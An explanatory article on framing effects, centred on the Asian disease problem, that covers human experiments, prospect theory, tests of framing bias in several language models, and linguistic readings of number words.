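# Framing effects as a test of consistency in language models

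## The Asian disease problem and description invariance

A framing effect is a change in people's choices caused by describing the same options differently. Psychologists look for it with a framing test, in which they word one decision in two ways and check whether the answers differ. The effect matters to theories of rational choice because someone who prefers one medical programme to another should, it seems, still prefer it when a colleague describes the outcomes in terms of deaths instead of survivors. Researchers now put the same questions to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The best-known framing test, the Asian disease problem, dates from 1981.

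### The question and the answers

The problem comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. They asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people. The students had to say which of two programmes to combat the disease they favoured, assuming that the stated consequences were exact scientific estimates. One group of 152 read the consequences as lives saved, and a separate group of 155 read them as deaths.

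| | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain frame (lives saved) | 200 people will be saved. **72% chose this** | One-third chance that all 600 are saved, two-thirds chance that nobody is. **28%** |
| Loss frame (deaths) | 400 people will die. **22% chose this** | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 do. **78%** |

The sure option has a certain outcome, while the gamble's outcome depends on chance. The framing gap is the share choosing the sure option in the gain frame minus the share choosing it in the loss frame. Here it is 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points.

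No student in these two groups answered both versions, so the figures do not show directly that anyone reversed a preference. But if the groups were alike, 72% of such students would take the sure option in the gain frame and only 22% in the loss frame, so at least 50%, and possibly as many as 72%, would take it in the first case and reject it in the second. A small gap supports a much weaker conclusion, because the gap would be zero even if half of a population switched in one direction and half in the other.

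Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in several other groups, including university faculty and physicians, so it is not a quirk of students.

### Equivalent descriptions

The two versions can be treated as one problem because their options match. If 600 people are at risk and 200 survive, 400 die, so the two sure options have the same result. The gambles also match, since a one-third chance that everyone lives is a one-third chance that nobody dies. Within each version, the gamble yields ⅓ × 600 + ⅔ × 0 = 200 survivors on average, the same number as the sure option.

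The test requires only that the two versions describe the same options. The sure option and the gamble save the same number of people on average, which keeps the choice close, but a person can reasonably prefer the certainty of the first or the second's chance of saving everyone. A person is inconsistent if they choose the sure option in one wording and the gamble in the other.

Two descriptions are extensionally equivalent when they are true of exactly the same outcomes. The term comes from logic, and the economist Kenneth Arrow applied it to choice. In *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, Arrow (1981) wrote that a rational choice depends on the set of available options and not on how anyone describes that set. One of his examples is a shopper whose income doubles on the day that every price doubles. The shopper can afford exactly the same baskets of goods as before, and economists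 assume the shopper will buy the same basket. In his other example, a study by McNeil and colleagues, preferences differed with the description. Of the physicians who read the chances of surviving two cancer treatments, 84% preferred surgery to radiation, compared with 50% in a group that read the chances of dying, which are one minus the chances of surviving.

Description invariance is the requirement that preferences should not depend on which of two equivalent descriptions of the options a person receives. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman ranked the principles behind the standard theory of choice by how hard they are to reject, with invariance at the top and cancellation at the bottom. Cancellation is the principle that a chooser should ignore any circumstance in which both options turn out alike, and many theorists had given it up. They considered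 invariance so basic that theorists usually build it into the way they write down the options instead of stating it as an axiom.

Suppose that a person's preferences form an ordering of outcomes, where an outcome can be a definite number of survivors or a lottery over such numbers. A description only identifies an outcome, so replacing it with another description of the same outcome doesn't change the ranking. Let *a* be the outcome in which 200 people survive for certain, and *b* the lottery with a one-third chance of 600 survivors and a two-thirds chance of none. Someone who prefers the sure option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame ranks *a* above *b* and also *b* above *a*, which is impossible in a single ordering.

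Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, gives the same verdict in numbers. Let *u*(*n*) be the utility of *n* survivors. A person who maximises expected utility takes the sure option if

*u*(200) > ⅓ *u*(600) + ⅔ *u*(0),

and this is the condition in both frames, because *u* applies to survivors however the questionnaire counts them. A utility function that flattens out as survivors increase explains the majority in the gain frame. One that steepens explains the majority in the loss frame. No single function explains a person who belongs to both majorities and strictly prefers the chosen option each time.

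Whether two problems are equivalent can depend on details that are easy to leave out. In another pair of problems, Tversky and Kahneman told one group to assume they were 300 dollars richer, then offered them a sure gain of 100 dollars or an even chance of gaining 200 or nothing. A second group started 500 dollars richer and chose between a sure loss of 100 dollars and an even chance of losing 200 or nothing. Both groups were in effect choosing between 400 dollars for certain and an even chance of 300 or 500, but 72% took the sure option in the gain version and only 36% did in the loss version. The versions are equivalent only because the starting sums differ. Without those sums, the second problem would be a sign reversal of the first, with gains turned into losses of the same size. The outcomes would then be different, and a person could answer the two problems differently without violating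 description invariance.

### Coherence and consistent answers

Preferences are coherent when they fit together as one ordering of outcomes. Nobody observes this coherence directly. A framing test collects answers, so it can show only whether those answers are consistent with each other.

Someone with coherent preferences can still give inconsistent answers. They might be indifferent between the programmes and, because the question doesn't allow a tie, pick one arbitrarily in each frame. They could also slip or misread the question. A respondent who always picks the first option, meanwhile, will look consistent as long as the order stays fixed, even without any preferences about the disease.

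Tversky and Kahneman described two mechanisms that would ensure invariance. One is to translate every description into a standard form before judging it, for example by recoding all deaths as survivors. The other is to judge options by their average outcomes, which requires no translation. In the disease problem, both options have the same average outcome, so a respondent who uses the second mechanism is indifferent between them. If the wording breaks the tie, a framing gap appears even though the respondent's preferences are consistent.

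Tie-breaking or carelessness probably doesn't explain most people's answers in 1981. On several occasions Tversky and Kahneman showed the same respondents both versions and discussed the conflict with them. Many still wanted the sure option when reading about lives saved and the gamble when reading about lives lost, though they also wanted their answers to be consistent. If the conflict came from tie-breaking or carelessness, it should have disappeared after that discussion. They compared the effect to a visual illusion, which persists after the viewer has measured the lines. This evidence is informal, since they gave no count of how many respondents felt this way, but it reflects preferences more directly than a pair of percentages from separate groups.

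Tversky and Kahneman noted that the coherence standard requires people to resolve an inconsistency but does not determine which answer they should give up. Nothing in the disease problem makes the sure option correct.

### Prospect theory's account

Tversky and Kahneman built prospect theory to describe how people choose, rather than how they should choose. Unlike expected utility theory, it holds that people value gains and losses relative to a reference point rather than final outcomes, and that they multiply those values by decision weights, which are distorted versions of the probabilities. The value function is concave for gains, so each additional life saved adds less value than the one before, and convex for losses, so each additional death subtracts less value than the one before. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, a property called loss aversion.

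The wording of the disease problem changes the reader's reference point. "Saved" encourages readers to start from 600 deaths and count the lives saved, so the sure option is a gain of 200, while "die" encourages them to start from no deaths, so the same option is a loss of 400.

Numbers make the consequence visible. From the choices of 25 graduate students among money gambles, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated a value function with a median exponent of 0.88 and a loss-aversion factor of 2.25:

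- for a gain of *x*, *v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88
- for a loss of *x*, *v*(−*x*) = −2.25 × *x*^0.88

Applying parameters for money to human lives is only illustrative, but the shape of the value function is what matters. This calculation leaves the probabilities undistorted. In the gain frame, the sure option is worth 200^0.88 ≈ 105.9 and the gamble is worth ⅓ × 600^0.88 ≈ 92.8, so the sure option has the higher value. In the loss frame, the sure option is worth −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −438.5 and the gamble is worth ⅔ × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) ≈ −417.7, so the gamble has the higher value.

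The reversal comes from the curvature of the value function. Saving 200 lives has about 38% of the value of saving 600, so saving 200 for certain looks better than a one-third chance of saving 600, which has 33% of that value. Similarly, 400 deaths are about 70% as bad as 600, so 400 certain deaths look worse than a two-thirds chance of 600, which is 67% as bad. Any exponent between 0 and 1 gives this pattern, and an exponent of 1 gives a tie in both frames. Loss aversion doesn't contribute to the reversal, because its factor of 2.25 multiplies both options in the loss frame and cancels.

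Decision weights strengthen the result. With the median estimates from 1992, a one-third chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.336, almost equal to the probability itself, but a two-thirds chance of a loss gets only about 0.564. In the loss frame, the gamble then has a value of roughly −353, compared with −438.5 for the sure option.

The calculation produces a reversal once the reference points are set, but someone has to choose them, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that no formal theory of framing was available for doing so. Taken literally, the calculation also predicts that everyone will choose the sure option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame. In fact, 28% of the students chose the gamble in the gain frame and 22% chose the sure option in the loss frame, though Tversky and Kahneman never claimed that the curve fitted everyone. A framing gap on its own is weak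 evidence for the mechanism, in people or in a language model, because other processes could produce the same percentages.

### Other kinds of framing

The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, in which the wording affects willingness to take a risk. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (1998), separated risky-choice framing from two other kinds that earlier studies had often grouped with it. Attribute framing changes how people evaluate a single feature of one thing. For example, people are more willing to accept a treatment with an 80% survival rate than one with a 20% mortality rate. Sher and McKenzie discuss this example in *Framing Effects and Rationality* (2008). Goal framing affects how persuasive a message is. A leaflet can stress what people gain by going for a screening test or what they lose by staying away. The framing gap defined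 above applies only to risky-choice framing, since the other kinds need not involve a sure option and a gamble.

### What a framing test assumes

A framing gap counts against description invariance only on three assumptions, and the disease problem puts some strain on each.

The descriptions must be equivalent. Sher and McKenzie point out that psychologists often don't define "equivalent". The most common standard is logical equivalence, which means that the truth of either description guarantees the truth of the other. "200 people will be saved" guarantees "400 people will die" only when combined with the background story, and only if exactly 600 lives are at stake and everyone the programme doesn't save dies.

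The person answering must also read the descriptions as equivalent. A reader who takes "200" to mean "at least 200" is comparing different outcomes in the two frames, and can rank the options differently without being inconsistent.

The two questions must differ only in their framing, but the 1981 versions also differed in other ways. The programmes were labelled A and B in one version and C and D in the other, which seems harmless for people. The incomplete description of the sure option is a more serious problem. In both frames, the description of the gamble gives both the good and the bad outcome, while that of the sure option mentions only the people saved or only the people who die. According to *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, a study of 81 variants of the problem, the usual pattern can grow, disappear or reverse depending on whether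 the descriptions give the positive information, the negative information or both. Some of the original 50-point difference may therefore be due to what the sure options left out.

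## What disease-type tests have found in language models

Since 2022, researchers have given language models the Asian disease problem and variations on it. Most models tested show a framing gap in the same direction as people, choosing the sure option more often when the options are described in terms of lives saved rather than lives lost. The gap differs widely in size between models, and for some it also changes a lot when researchers reword the scenario without changing the frame.

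### How the test works

A test of one model takes five steps.

1. The researcher writes a scenario with a sure option and a gamble, once in the gain frame and once in the loss frame.
2. The prompt, which is the text sent to the model, asks for a single letter, A or B. This forced choice makes answers easy to count, though it leaves no room for "either" or "it depends".
3. Every run starts a fresh conversation, so the model has no record of its earlier answers.
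4. The researcher repeats each version many times, usually varying which option comes first.
5. The researcher calculates the framing gap from the two percentages of sure choices.

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each frame 120 times. The model chose the sure option in all 120 gain-frame runs and in 46 of the 120 loss-frame runs (38.3%), a gap of 61.7 percentage points.

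Repetition is necessary because a model's answers are partly random. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software around it draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At 1.0 the draws follow the model's own probabilities, and at 0 the software takes the most probable word, so repeated runs give much the same answer. The 38% above therefore estimates how likely the model is to choose the sure option under those prompts. The 120 runs are repeated draws from one model, so they are not equivalent to a sample of 120 people.

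A language model can answer the gain and loss versions of a problem in separate conversations, with no memory of having seen the other version. A person who has just answered the gain version remembers it when the loss version arrives, and may adjust the second answer to match. Tversky and Kahneman needed separate groups to avoid this. In a comparison of groups, people who would switch in opposite directions can cancel out, leaving no gap between the frames. This can't happen with one model and one pair of prompts, because the model has a single probability of choosing a given option in each frame, and the gap is the difference between the two. Switches can still cancel out if the researcher averages over several scenarios.

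### Early tests

Jones and Steinhardt (2022) gave a shortened disease problem to a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*. They varied the number of people at risk from 60 to 6,000 and the fraction saved by the sure option from one-sixth to five-sixths. The gamble's chance of success always equalled that fraction, so both options saved the same number on average. They also switched the order of the options and the letters that labelled them, making 704 prompts.

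| Gamble's chance of success | Chose gamble, gain frame | Chose gamble, loss frame | Framing gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below one-half | 11.3% | 60.0% | 48.7 |
| One-half | 21.9% | 46.9% | 25.0 |
| Above one-half | 84.4% | 93.8% | 9.4 |

The top row includes the original problem's one-third chance of success, and its gap is almost the same as the 50-point gap found in 1981. At high chances of success, the gap mostly disappears because GPT-3 usually took the gamble in both frames.

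Prospect theory doesn't predict that shift. With the exponent of 0.88 used earlier, saving five-sixths of the people for certain has about 85% of the value of saving everyone, while a five-sixths chance of saving everyone has 83%. Decision weights widen that margin, because the median estimates from 1992 give a five-sixths chance a weight of only about 0.64. People should therefore prefer the sure option in the gain frame. By the same estimates, they should prefer the gamble in that frame only when success is unlikely: a one-sixth chance gets a weight of about 0.24, while saving one-sixth of the people for certain has about 21% of the value of saving everyone. GPT-3 did the reverse, mostly avoiding the gamble when the chance of success was below one-half and taking it when the chance was higher. Jones and Steinhardt suggested that people might do the same, since a gamble that will probably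 succeed is less risky, but they didn't test any people. GPT-3 resembled people only in the size of the gap between frames when the chance was below one-half. The students tested in 1981 took the gamble more often than GPT-3 in both frames, 28% of the time in the gain frame and 78% in the loss frame. The prompts also read "Exactly 200 people will be saved", which makes it harder to explain the gap by a reading of 200 as "at least 200".

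A second study of GPT-3 is often mentioned alongside these tests, although it didn't use the disease problem. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, reported a framing effect in choices between money gambles. Chandramouli and Gernand attribute the finding to classic vignettes, but none of the study's 12 vignettes is a disease problem. One of the pairs of money problems that Binz and Schulz compared has the structure of a framing test. In one version, the model starts with 1,000 dollars and chooses between a certain gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 1,000. In the other, it starts with 2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both versions offer 1,500 dollars for certain or an even chance of ending with 1,000 or 2,000. GPT-3's probability of choosing the gamble was 0.52 in the gain version and 0.62 in the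 loss version.

The first chat models got a much rougher test, with only one answer recorded per frame. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, Talboy and Fuller (2023) gave the disease problem to ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard in March 2023, and to both again in August along with GPT-4. ChatGPT-3.5 chose the sure option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame in both months. GPT-4 did the same in August, as did Bard in March, but in August Bard chose the sure option in both frames.

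A single answer to each frame is weak evidence for or against a framing effect. A model that takes the sure option 70% of the time in both frames has a framing gap of zero, but one answer from each frame will still disagree in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases. Bard's change could reflect a model update or chance. The loss-frame prompt was also unusual because it introduced Programs C and D as replacements for Programs A and B with "all else the same", which makes sense only to a reader who has already seen the gain version. If the researchers sent it in the same conversation, the models had the gain version and their earlier answers in context when they responded.

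In both frames, GPT-4 calculated that the two programmes had the same average result (200 saved in the gain frame, 400 dead in the loss frame). It then chose the sure option in the gain frame, explaining that the result was guaranteed, and the gamble in the loss frame, explaining that it offered a chance of no deaths. This resembles the tie-breaking described earlier, but it is only one pair of replies, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

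### Six models and four scenarios

Chandramouli and Gernand ran a far larger test in November 2026, with 11,519 choices. They tested three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. They turned off Gemini 2.5 Flash's ability to work through a problem before replying, so that every model answered directly.

Their four scenarios each put 600 units at risk: people in a disease outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, pieces of municipal equipment in a storm, or hectares of forest in a wildfire. The sure option always saves 200 units, and the gamble saves all or none. The gamble has a 1-in-3 chance of success in the outbreak and the storm. In the fund and the wildfire, the text gives only a range of 10% to 50%, so the gamble could save anywhere from 60 to 300 units on average. The framing test is still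 valid because it requires the two wordings to be equivalent, not the two options to have the same average outcome.

In the original set, the outbreak and the fund appeared only as gains, and the storm and the wildfire only as losses, so any difference between the frames could have come from the topics. The tests on models added a mirrored version of each scenario, with the same facts in the opposite frame. The mirrored outbreak offers a sure option in which "400 people will die for certain". The tests also included two paraphrases of each original scenario that kept its numbers and frame.

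Before choosing, a model could open information cards about the two options. The seven cards covered cost, benefits, timing, reliability, worst case, side effects and who is affected, and the limit on how many a model could open was 0, 2, 3 or 4. Each model answered every version 30 times at every limit, each time in a new conversation and with the sure option in a random position.

The main comparison leaves out the paraphrases and weights each topic equally in both frames, with 120 runs per frame (119 in one case, excluding a faulty run).

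| Model | Chose sure option with no cards, gain / loss | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

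With no cards, every model took the sure option much more often in the gain frame than in the loss frame, as people do, and for four of the six the gap exceeded the 50 points that Tversky and Kahneman found. The models differ mainly in the loss frame. They took the sure option 83% to 100% of the time in the gain frame, but between 5% (Llama 4 Maverick) and 70% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of the time in the loss frame. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still took the sure option more often than not in the loss frame, while the other four models usually took the gamble.

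### What the information cards changed

Every gap was smaller with 2 cards than with none. This may be because a model with more information relies less on the wording, but the design leaves open at least three other explanations.

Most of the details the cards added counted against the gamble, such as delayed effects, unknown side effects, or a failure that would reach more people. Only the benefits card gave a reason to take it. The models also tended to open the cards on reliability and the worst case, which repeat the gamble's uncertainty and its downside. With any cards available, every model took the sure option 96% to 100% of the time in the gain frame, so that rate could hardly rise. A general push towards the sure option would therefore show up only in the loss frame, and it would shrink the gap between the frames even if the model remained just as sensitive to the wording.

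The cards also restated the outcomes. In both frames of the outbreak scenario, the benefits card mentioned the 200 people saved and the worst-case card mentioned the 400 not saved. A model that opened both cards had read the outcome in both forms, so the smaller gap might come from that restatement and not from the new facts about cost or timing.

Finally, the prompt format differed when cards were available. The model answered right after reading the scenario when there were no cards, but otherwise it first selected cards, read them, and then answered. Some of the drop between 0 and 2 cards may come from this extra step.

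The comparison between 2 and 4 cards is cleaner because the format stays the same, although a higher limit changes which cards a model reads as well as how many. From 2 cards to 4, the gap fell by 7 to 13 points for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, but grew by 8 points for Qwen3 235B and by 30 for GPT-4o-mini. In the loss frame, GPT-4o-mini chose the sure option in 60% of runs with 2 cards and 34% with 4, even though it read more material against the gamble, so the slant of the cards can't explain all of the results. Between 0 and 4 cards, the share of loss-frame runs in which GPT-4o-mini chose the sure option rose from 23% to 34%, but its gap still widened because the share rose more in the gain frame.

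### The 10-point threshold

With enough runs, even a tiny gap becomes statistically detectable, so Chandramouli and Gernand set a threshold for gaps that matter in practice. They called a model "swayed" if its gap was at least 10 points in either direction and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. They called it "within threshold" only if the whole interval lay between −10 and +10. Everything else was inconclusive, including small gaps whose intervals extended beyond that range.

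All six models were swayed with no cards. Of the 18 combinations of model and nonzero card limit, 10 were swayed, 6 were inconclusive and 2 were within the threshold. Those two were Qwen3 235B with 2 cards and GPT-4.1 with 4. Neither is a secure pass, because Qwen3's gap was back at 10 points with 4 cards and GPT-4.1's interval ran from 0.3 to 9.4.

The 10-point threshold is a judgement. With a threshold of 5 points no result would have passed, and with 15 points six would have. Chandramouli and Gernand fixed it after a first study of 360 runs and before the other 11,160, which limits how far they could have fitted it to the results. A result could also pass even if the wording had an effect. In a regression that adjusted for topic and version, they found a significant effect of the loss frame for every model at every card limit, except for Qwen3 at 2 cards.

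### The outbreak worded as deaths

With no cards, every model had a gap of at least 23 points on both the original and the mirrored scenarios, so the choice of topics doesn't explain the main result. With cards, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had gaps of 0 to 2 points on the original scenarios but larger gaps on the mirrored ones. At 2, 3 and 4 cards, the mirrored gaps were 22, 12 and 7 points for GPT-4.1, and 29, 17 and 10 points for GPT-4o.

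Nearly all of this gap came from the outbreak scenario worded as deaths. In the runs with cards, GPT-4.1 chose the sure option for that version in 66 of 90 cases and GPT-4o in 59 of 90. Both models chose the sure option at least 96% of the time in every other scenario, in either frame. Without the outbreak scenario, the overall gap with cards would have been at most 1 point for GPT-4.1 and 3 points for GPT-4o.

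If the test had included only the original four scenarios, these two models would have looked almost perfectly consistent once they could read cards. Their inconsistency appeared in the added scenario, which is the closest to the published disease problem. Chandramouli and Gernand suggest that the models respond either to a pattern familiar from their training data or to the explicit mention of death, but they tested neither explanation. They add that the two outbreak versions may not be exact complements, since one states only how many people are saved.

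The other models don't share this pattern. GPT-4o-mini took the sure option least often when the reserve fund scenario, which involves no deaths, was worded as a loss (19 of 90 runs with cards). Llama 4 Maverick took it in 46 of 90 runs both for the outbreak worded as deaths and for the storm damage. A framing gap can therefore occur without whatever makes the death wording special for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

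### Paraphrases

GPT-4.1's gap of 62 points with no cards has a confidence interval of 52 to 70, but that interval reflects only the randomness of repeated runs on the same sentences. It doesn't cover variation from rewording the sentences, which the paraphrases measure.

With no cards, the gap varied across the original wording and the two paraphrases by 7 points for the most consistent model and 50 for the least. A spread of 50 points is as large as the whole effect in the 1981 experiment. With cards, the spread fell to 12 points or less for four models and to at most 20 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it stayed between 35 and 48 for GPT-4o-mini. Each version had 60 runs per frame, so chance could explain differences of a few points but not differences of 35 or 50.

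Only the original scenarios had paraphrases, so each of these gaps compares the outbreak and the fund with the storm and the wildfire, which mixes the effect of topic with the effect of frame. Some of the paraphrases may also have changed more than the style. For example, one paraphrase of the outbreak adds "exactly" to the promise to save 200 people. Even so, the framing gap can differ greatly between reasonable wordings, and most of the early tests used only one.

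### The comparison with students

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students at Pennsylvania State University, who could open as many as four cards in each. When students opened at most one card, they took the sure option in 69% of gain-frame decisions and 49% of loss-frame decisions, a gap of 19 points. When they opened more, there was no clear gap. The difference was −4 points when they opened two or three cards and 6 points when they opened all four, and both estimates had wide intervals.

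This can't show that reading more reduces framing in people, although it looks like the fall in the models' gaps. The students never saw the mirrored versions. They answered about the outbreak and the fund first, always as gains, and then about the storm and the wildfire, always as losses. Topic, order and wording changed together, so any of them could have produced the 19 points. The students also chose how many cards to open, and they opened fewer as the survey went on. They opened all four in 54% of the gain-frame decisions but 34% of the loss-frame ones. Those who kept reading may have been more interested or less tired. For the same reasons, the 19 points can't serve as a human baseline for the models' 27 to 79.

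### Models released in 2026

Only one model released in 2026, TypeSafe's Jev, appears to have a published disease-type result. Jev returns a probability for each listed answer instead of writing text, and its official choice is the answer with the highest probability. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev the original disease problem and an edited version, with 250 runs for each frame and each order of the options.

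Jev's choices are close to consistent across frames. On the original problem, it took the sure option in 100% of gain-frame runs and 97% of loss-frame runs, a gap of 3 points. On the edited version, it took the sure option every time. But on the original problem, the probability it assigned to the gamble was 34 points higher in the loss frame. The confidence scores that Imperatrice and colleagues report imply a rise from roughly 5% to roughly 40%, so the probability almost never passed 50% and the choice almost never changed. If software had drawn Jev's answers at random from those probabilities, as it does for a chat model at a temperature of 1.0, the gap in choices would have been about 34 points. A program that acts only when a probability passes a cut-off could also act in one frame and not in the other.

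In the edited version, the loss frame lowered Jev's probability of choosing the gamble by about 11 points, the opposite of what prospect theory predicts. This suggests that Jev's human-like shift on the famous wording may be specific to that wording, although one edited scenario is not enough to establish a rule.

The main gap in the evidence is that no disease-type result seems to exist for the 2026 flagship models of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The six models Chandramouli and Gernand tested all came out before 2026, and none was from Anthropic, although they used the company's Claude Opus 5.5 to write their paraphrases. They also tested no reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. There is reason to expect reasoning models to respond differently. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues in which reasoning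 models were not sensitive to the frame, and *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, resisted framing more than others did. The gaps of 27 to 79 points come from older models answering directly, so they are a poor guide to what a newer model would do with the same question. These percentages also don't carry over to requests for advice, where the model has no sure option and gamble to choose between, though *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), by Zhang and colleagues, found that gain or loss wording changed the type of recommendation in about a third of matched cases.

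## What "200 people will be saved" can mean

In *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, Mandel (2015) uses the term "proof by arithmetic" for the argument that "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" describe the same outcome because 600 minus 200 is 400. The argument works only if every number is read as exact, but neither option includes the word "exactly".

Claus and Walch (2024), in *Numeral Modification and Framing Effects*, distinguish four readings of a number that stands alone, without a word such as "exactly" beside it:

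- On the exact reading, "200" means 200, no more and no fewer. "A bicycle has two wheels" works this way.
- On the lower-bound reading, it means at least 200. If someone needs to borrow two chairs and a colleague replies "I've got two chairs in my office", the reply is true even if the office has five.
- On the upper-bound reading, it means at most 200. "She can have 2,000 calories without putting on weight" sets a ceiling.
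- On the approximate reading, it means roughly 200. For most purposes, a village of 203 people has 200 inhabitants.

### Four accounts of number words

Linguists agree that a number word can have different readings, but not on which reading belongs to the word itself and which ones listeners infer from context.

According to Horn and Levinson, "two" means "at least two" and the listener infers the upper limit, as with the word "some". A person who says "I ate some of the ice cream" has not strictly denied eating all of it. The listener infers "not all" because a cooperative speaker who had eaten all of it would have said so. Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature, and a speaker can cancel it without contradiction, as in "I ate some of it. In fact, I ate all of it."

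Numbers seem to behave in the same way. *A scalar semantics for scalar readings of number words* sets out Horn's evidence that "Kim read three of the articles, if not more" sounds natural, while "if not fewer" sounds wrong. This suggests that the minimum is part of the number's meaning and the maximum is inferred. On this account, "200 people will be saved" means that at least 200 will. The reader adds "and no more" because an official who expected 300 survivors would have given that figure.

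Breheny starts from the opposite assumption, that "two" means exactly two and context can loosen it. Huang, Spelke and Snedeker (2013), in *What Exactly do Numbers Mean?*, apply this to the example of the two chairs. The request made a set of two chairs relevant, and the reply is about that set, not the other three chairs. Similarly, "200 people" could refer to the 200 whom a programme is sure to reach, leaving open what happens to anyone else.

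Breheny's account also explains a difference between numbers and "some". "Everyone who ate some of their berries felt fine" naturally includes the people who ate all of theirs. "Everyone who ate two of their berries felt fine" can be true even if people who ate three fell ill. Listeners normally drop scalar implicatures in this kind of sentence, so if the upper limit of "two" were an implicature, it should disappear here too.

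A third possibility is that number words are ambiguous. The linguist Geurts, in *Take 'five'*, gives them several related senses, of which the exact one is primary. If #*x* is the number of members in a group *x*, "Five cows mooed" can mean either of the following:

- ∃!*x* [#*x* = 5 ∧ cow(*x*) ∧ moo(*x*)]: there is one and only one group of five mooing cows.
- ∃*x* [#*x* = 5 ∧ cow(*x*) ∧ moo(*x*)]: there is a group of five mooing cows.

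The first is true only if exactly five cows mooed, because six mooing cows would contain six different groups of five. The second is true if five or more mooed, because any larger group of mooing cows includes a group of five. In the second sense, "200 people will be saved" means that there is a group of 200 people who will be saved, which is also true if 350 are.

Geurts argues that context alone can't produce every "at least" reading. "You must take five cards" can leave the player free to take a sixth. If "five" had only its exact sense, the sentence would forbid a sixth card, and an inference from context couldn't remove that ban. "At most" readings don't need a separate sense, because someone who hears "You may attend six courses" can infer that five are also allowed and seven are not.

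Carston holds that number words are neutral and that context has to supply the reading, as it does with possessives: "Fred's cow" can be the cow that Fred owns or one that Fred saw. Geurts objects that possessives allow indefinitely many interpretations while "five" allows only a handful, so the word itself must restrict them somehow.

The evidence from children favours the view that the basic meaning of a number is exact. In an experiment by Papafragou and Musolino that Geurts describes, Greek-speaking five-year-olds accepted "Some of the horses jumped over the fence" 87.5% of the time when all the horses had jumped. When three horses had jumped, they accepted "Two of the horses jumped over the fence" only 35% of the time. If "two" worked like "some", the rates should have been similar. A defender of Horn and Levinson could reply that children learn early, through counting, to add the upper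 limit to numbers. Huang and colleagues therefore designed a task in which listeners had no reason to infer an upper limit, and both adults and children aged two and three still interpreted numbers as exact. Geurts notes that Horn had abandoned the lower-bound account of numbers long before then. A lower-bound reading of the disease problem is still possible, though, because all four accounts allow one in the right context.

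### How "at least" breaks the equivalence

Let *S* be the number of survivors among the 600 people, so that 600 − *S* die. On the lower-bound reading, the sure option in the gain frame means that at least 200 people survive, or *S* ≥ 200. In the loss frame, it means that at least 400 die, so 600 − *S* ≥ 400, which rearranges to *S* ≤ 200. The gain frame therefore sets a minimum number of survivors while the loss frame sets a maximum, and both descriptions are true only if *S* = 200.

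| Reading of "200" and "400" | Survivors in the gain frame | Survivors in the loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 200 | 200 |
| Lower-bound | 200 to 600 | 0 to 200 |
| Upper-bound | 0 to 200 | 200 to 600 |
| Approximate (give or take 20) | 180 to 220 | 180 to 220 |

Reading "200" as "about 200" does little to undermine the equivalence of the "saved" and "die" descriptions, because it limits the number from both above and below. The philosopher Fisher (2020), in *Rationalising Framing Effects*, groups this reading with the exact one for that reason.

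Reading the numbers as lower bounds doesn't change the gamble. Saving at least 600 of 600 people means saving all of them, and "nobody" means zero. Chances of at least one-third and at least two-thirds must be exactly that, because they already add up to one. This assumes that exactly 600 people are at risk. A reader who thought the disease threatened at least 600 people would have no fixed total from which to subtract the number saved.

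Suppose a reader adopts the lower-bound reading and considers every number in the range equally likely. The expected number of survivors is then:

- sure option, gain frame: (200 + 600) / 2 = 400
- sure option, loss frame: (0 + 200) / 2 = 100
- gamble, either frame: 200, as on the exact reading

An agent that only maximises expected survivors will choose the sure option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame, the reversal Tversky and Kahneman found in 1981. Its preferences are coherent, since it ranks 400 above 200 and 200 above 100 in both frames. Its attitude to risk is also the same in both, so the explanation doesn't need prospect theory's value function. Mandel makes the same point more generally, arguing that the classic pattern may maximise expected utility for people who read the numbers as minimums.

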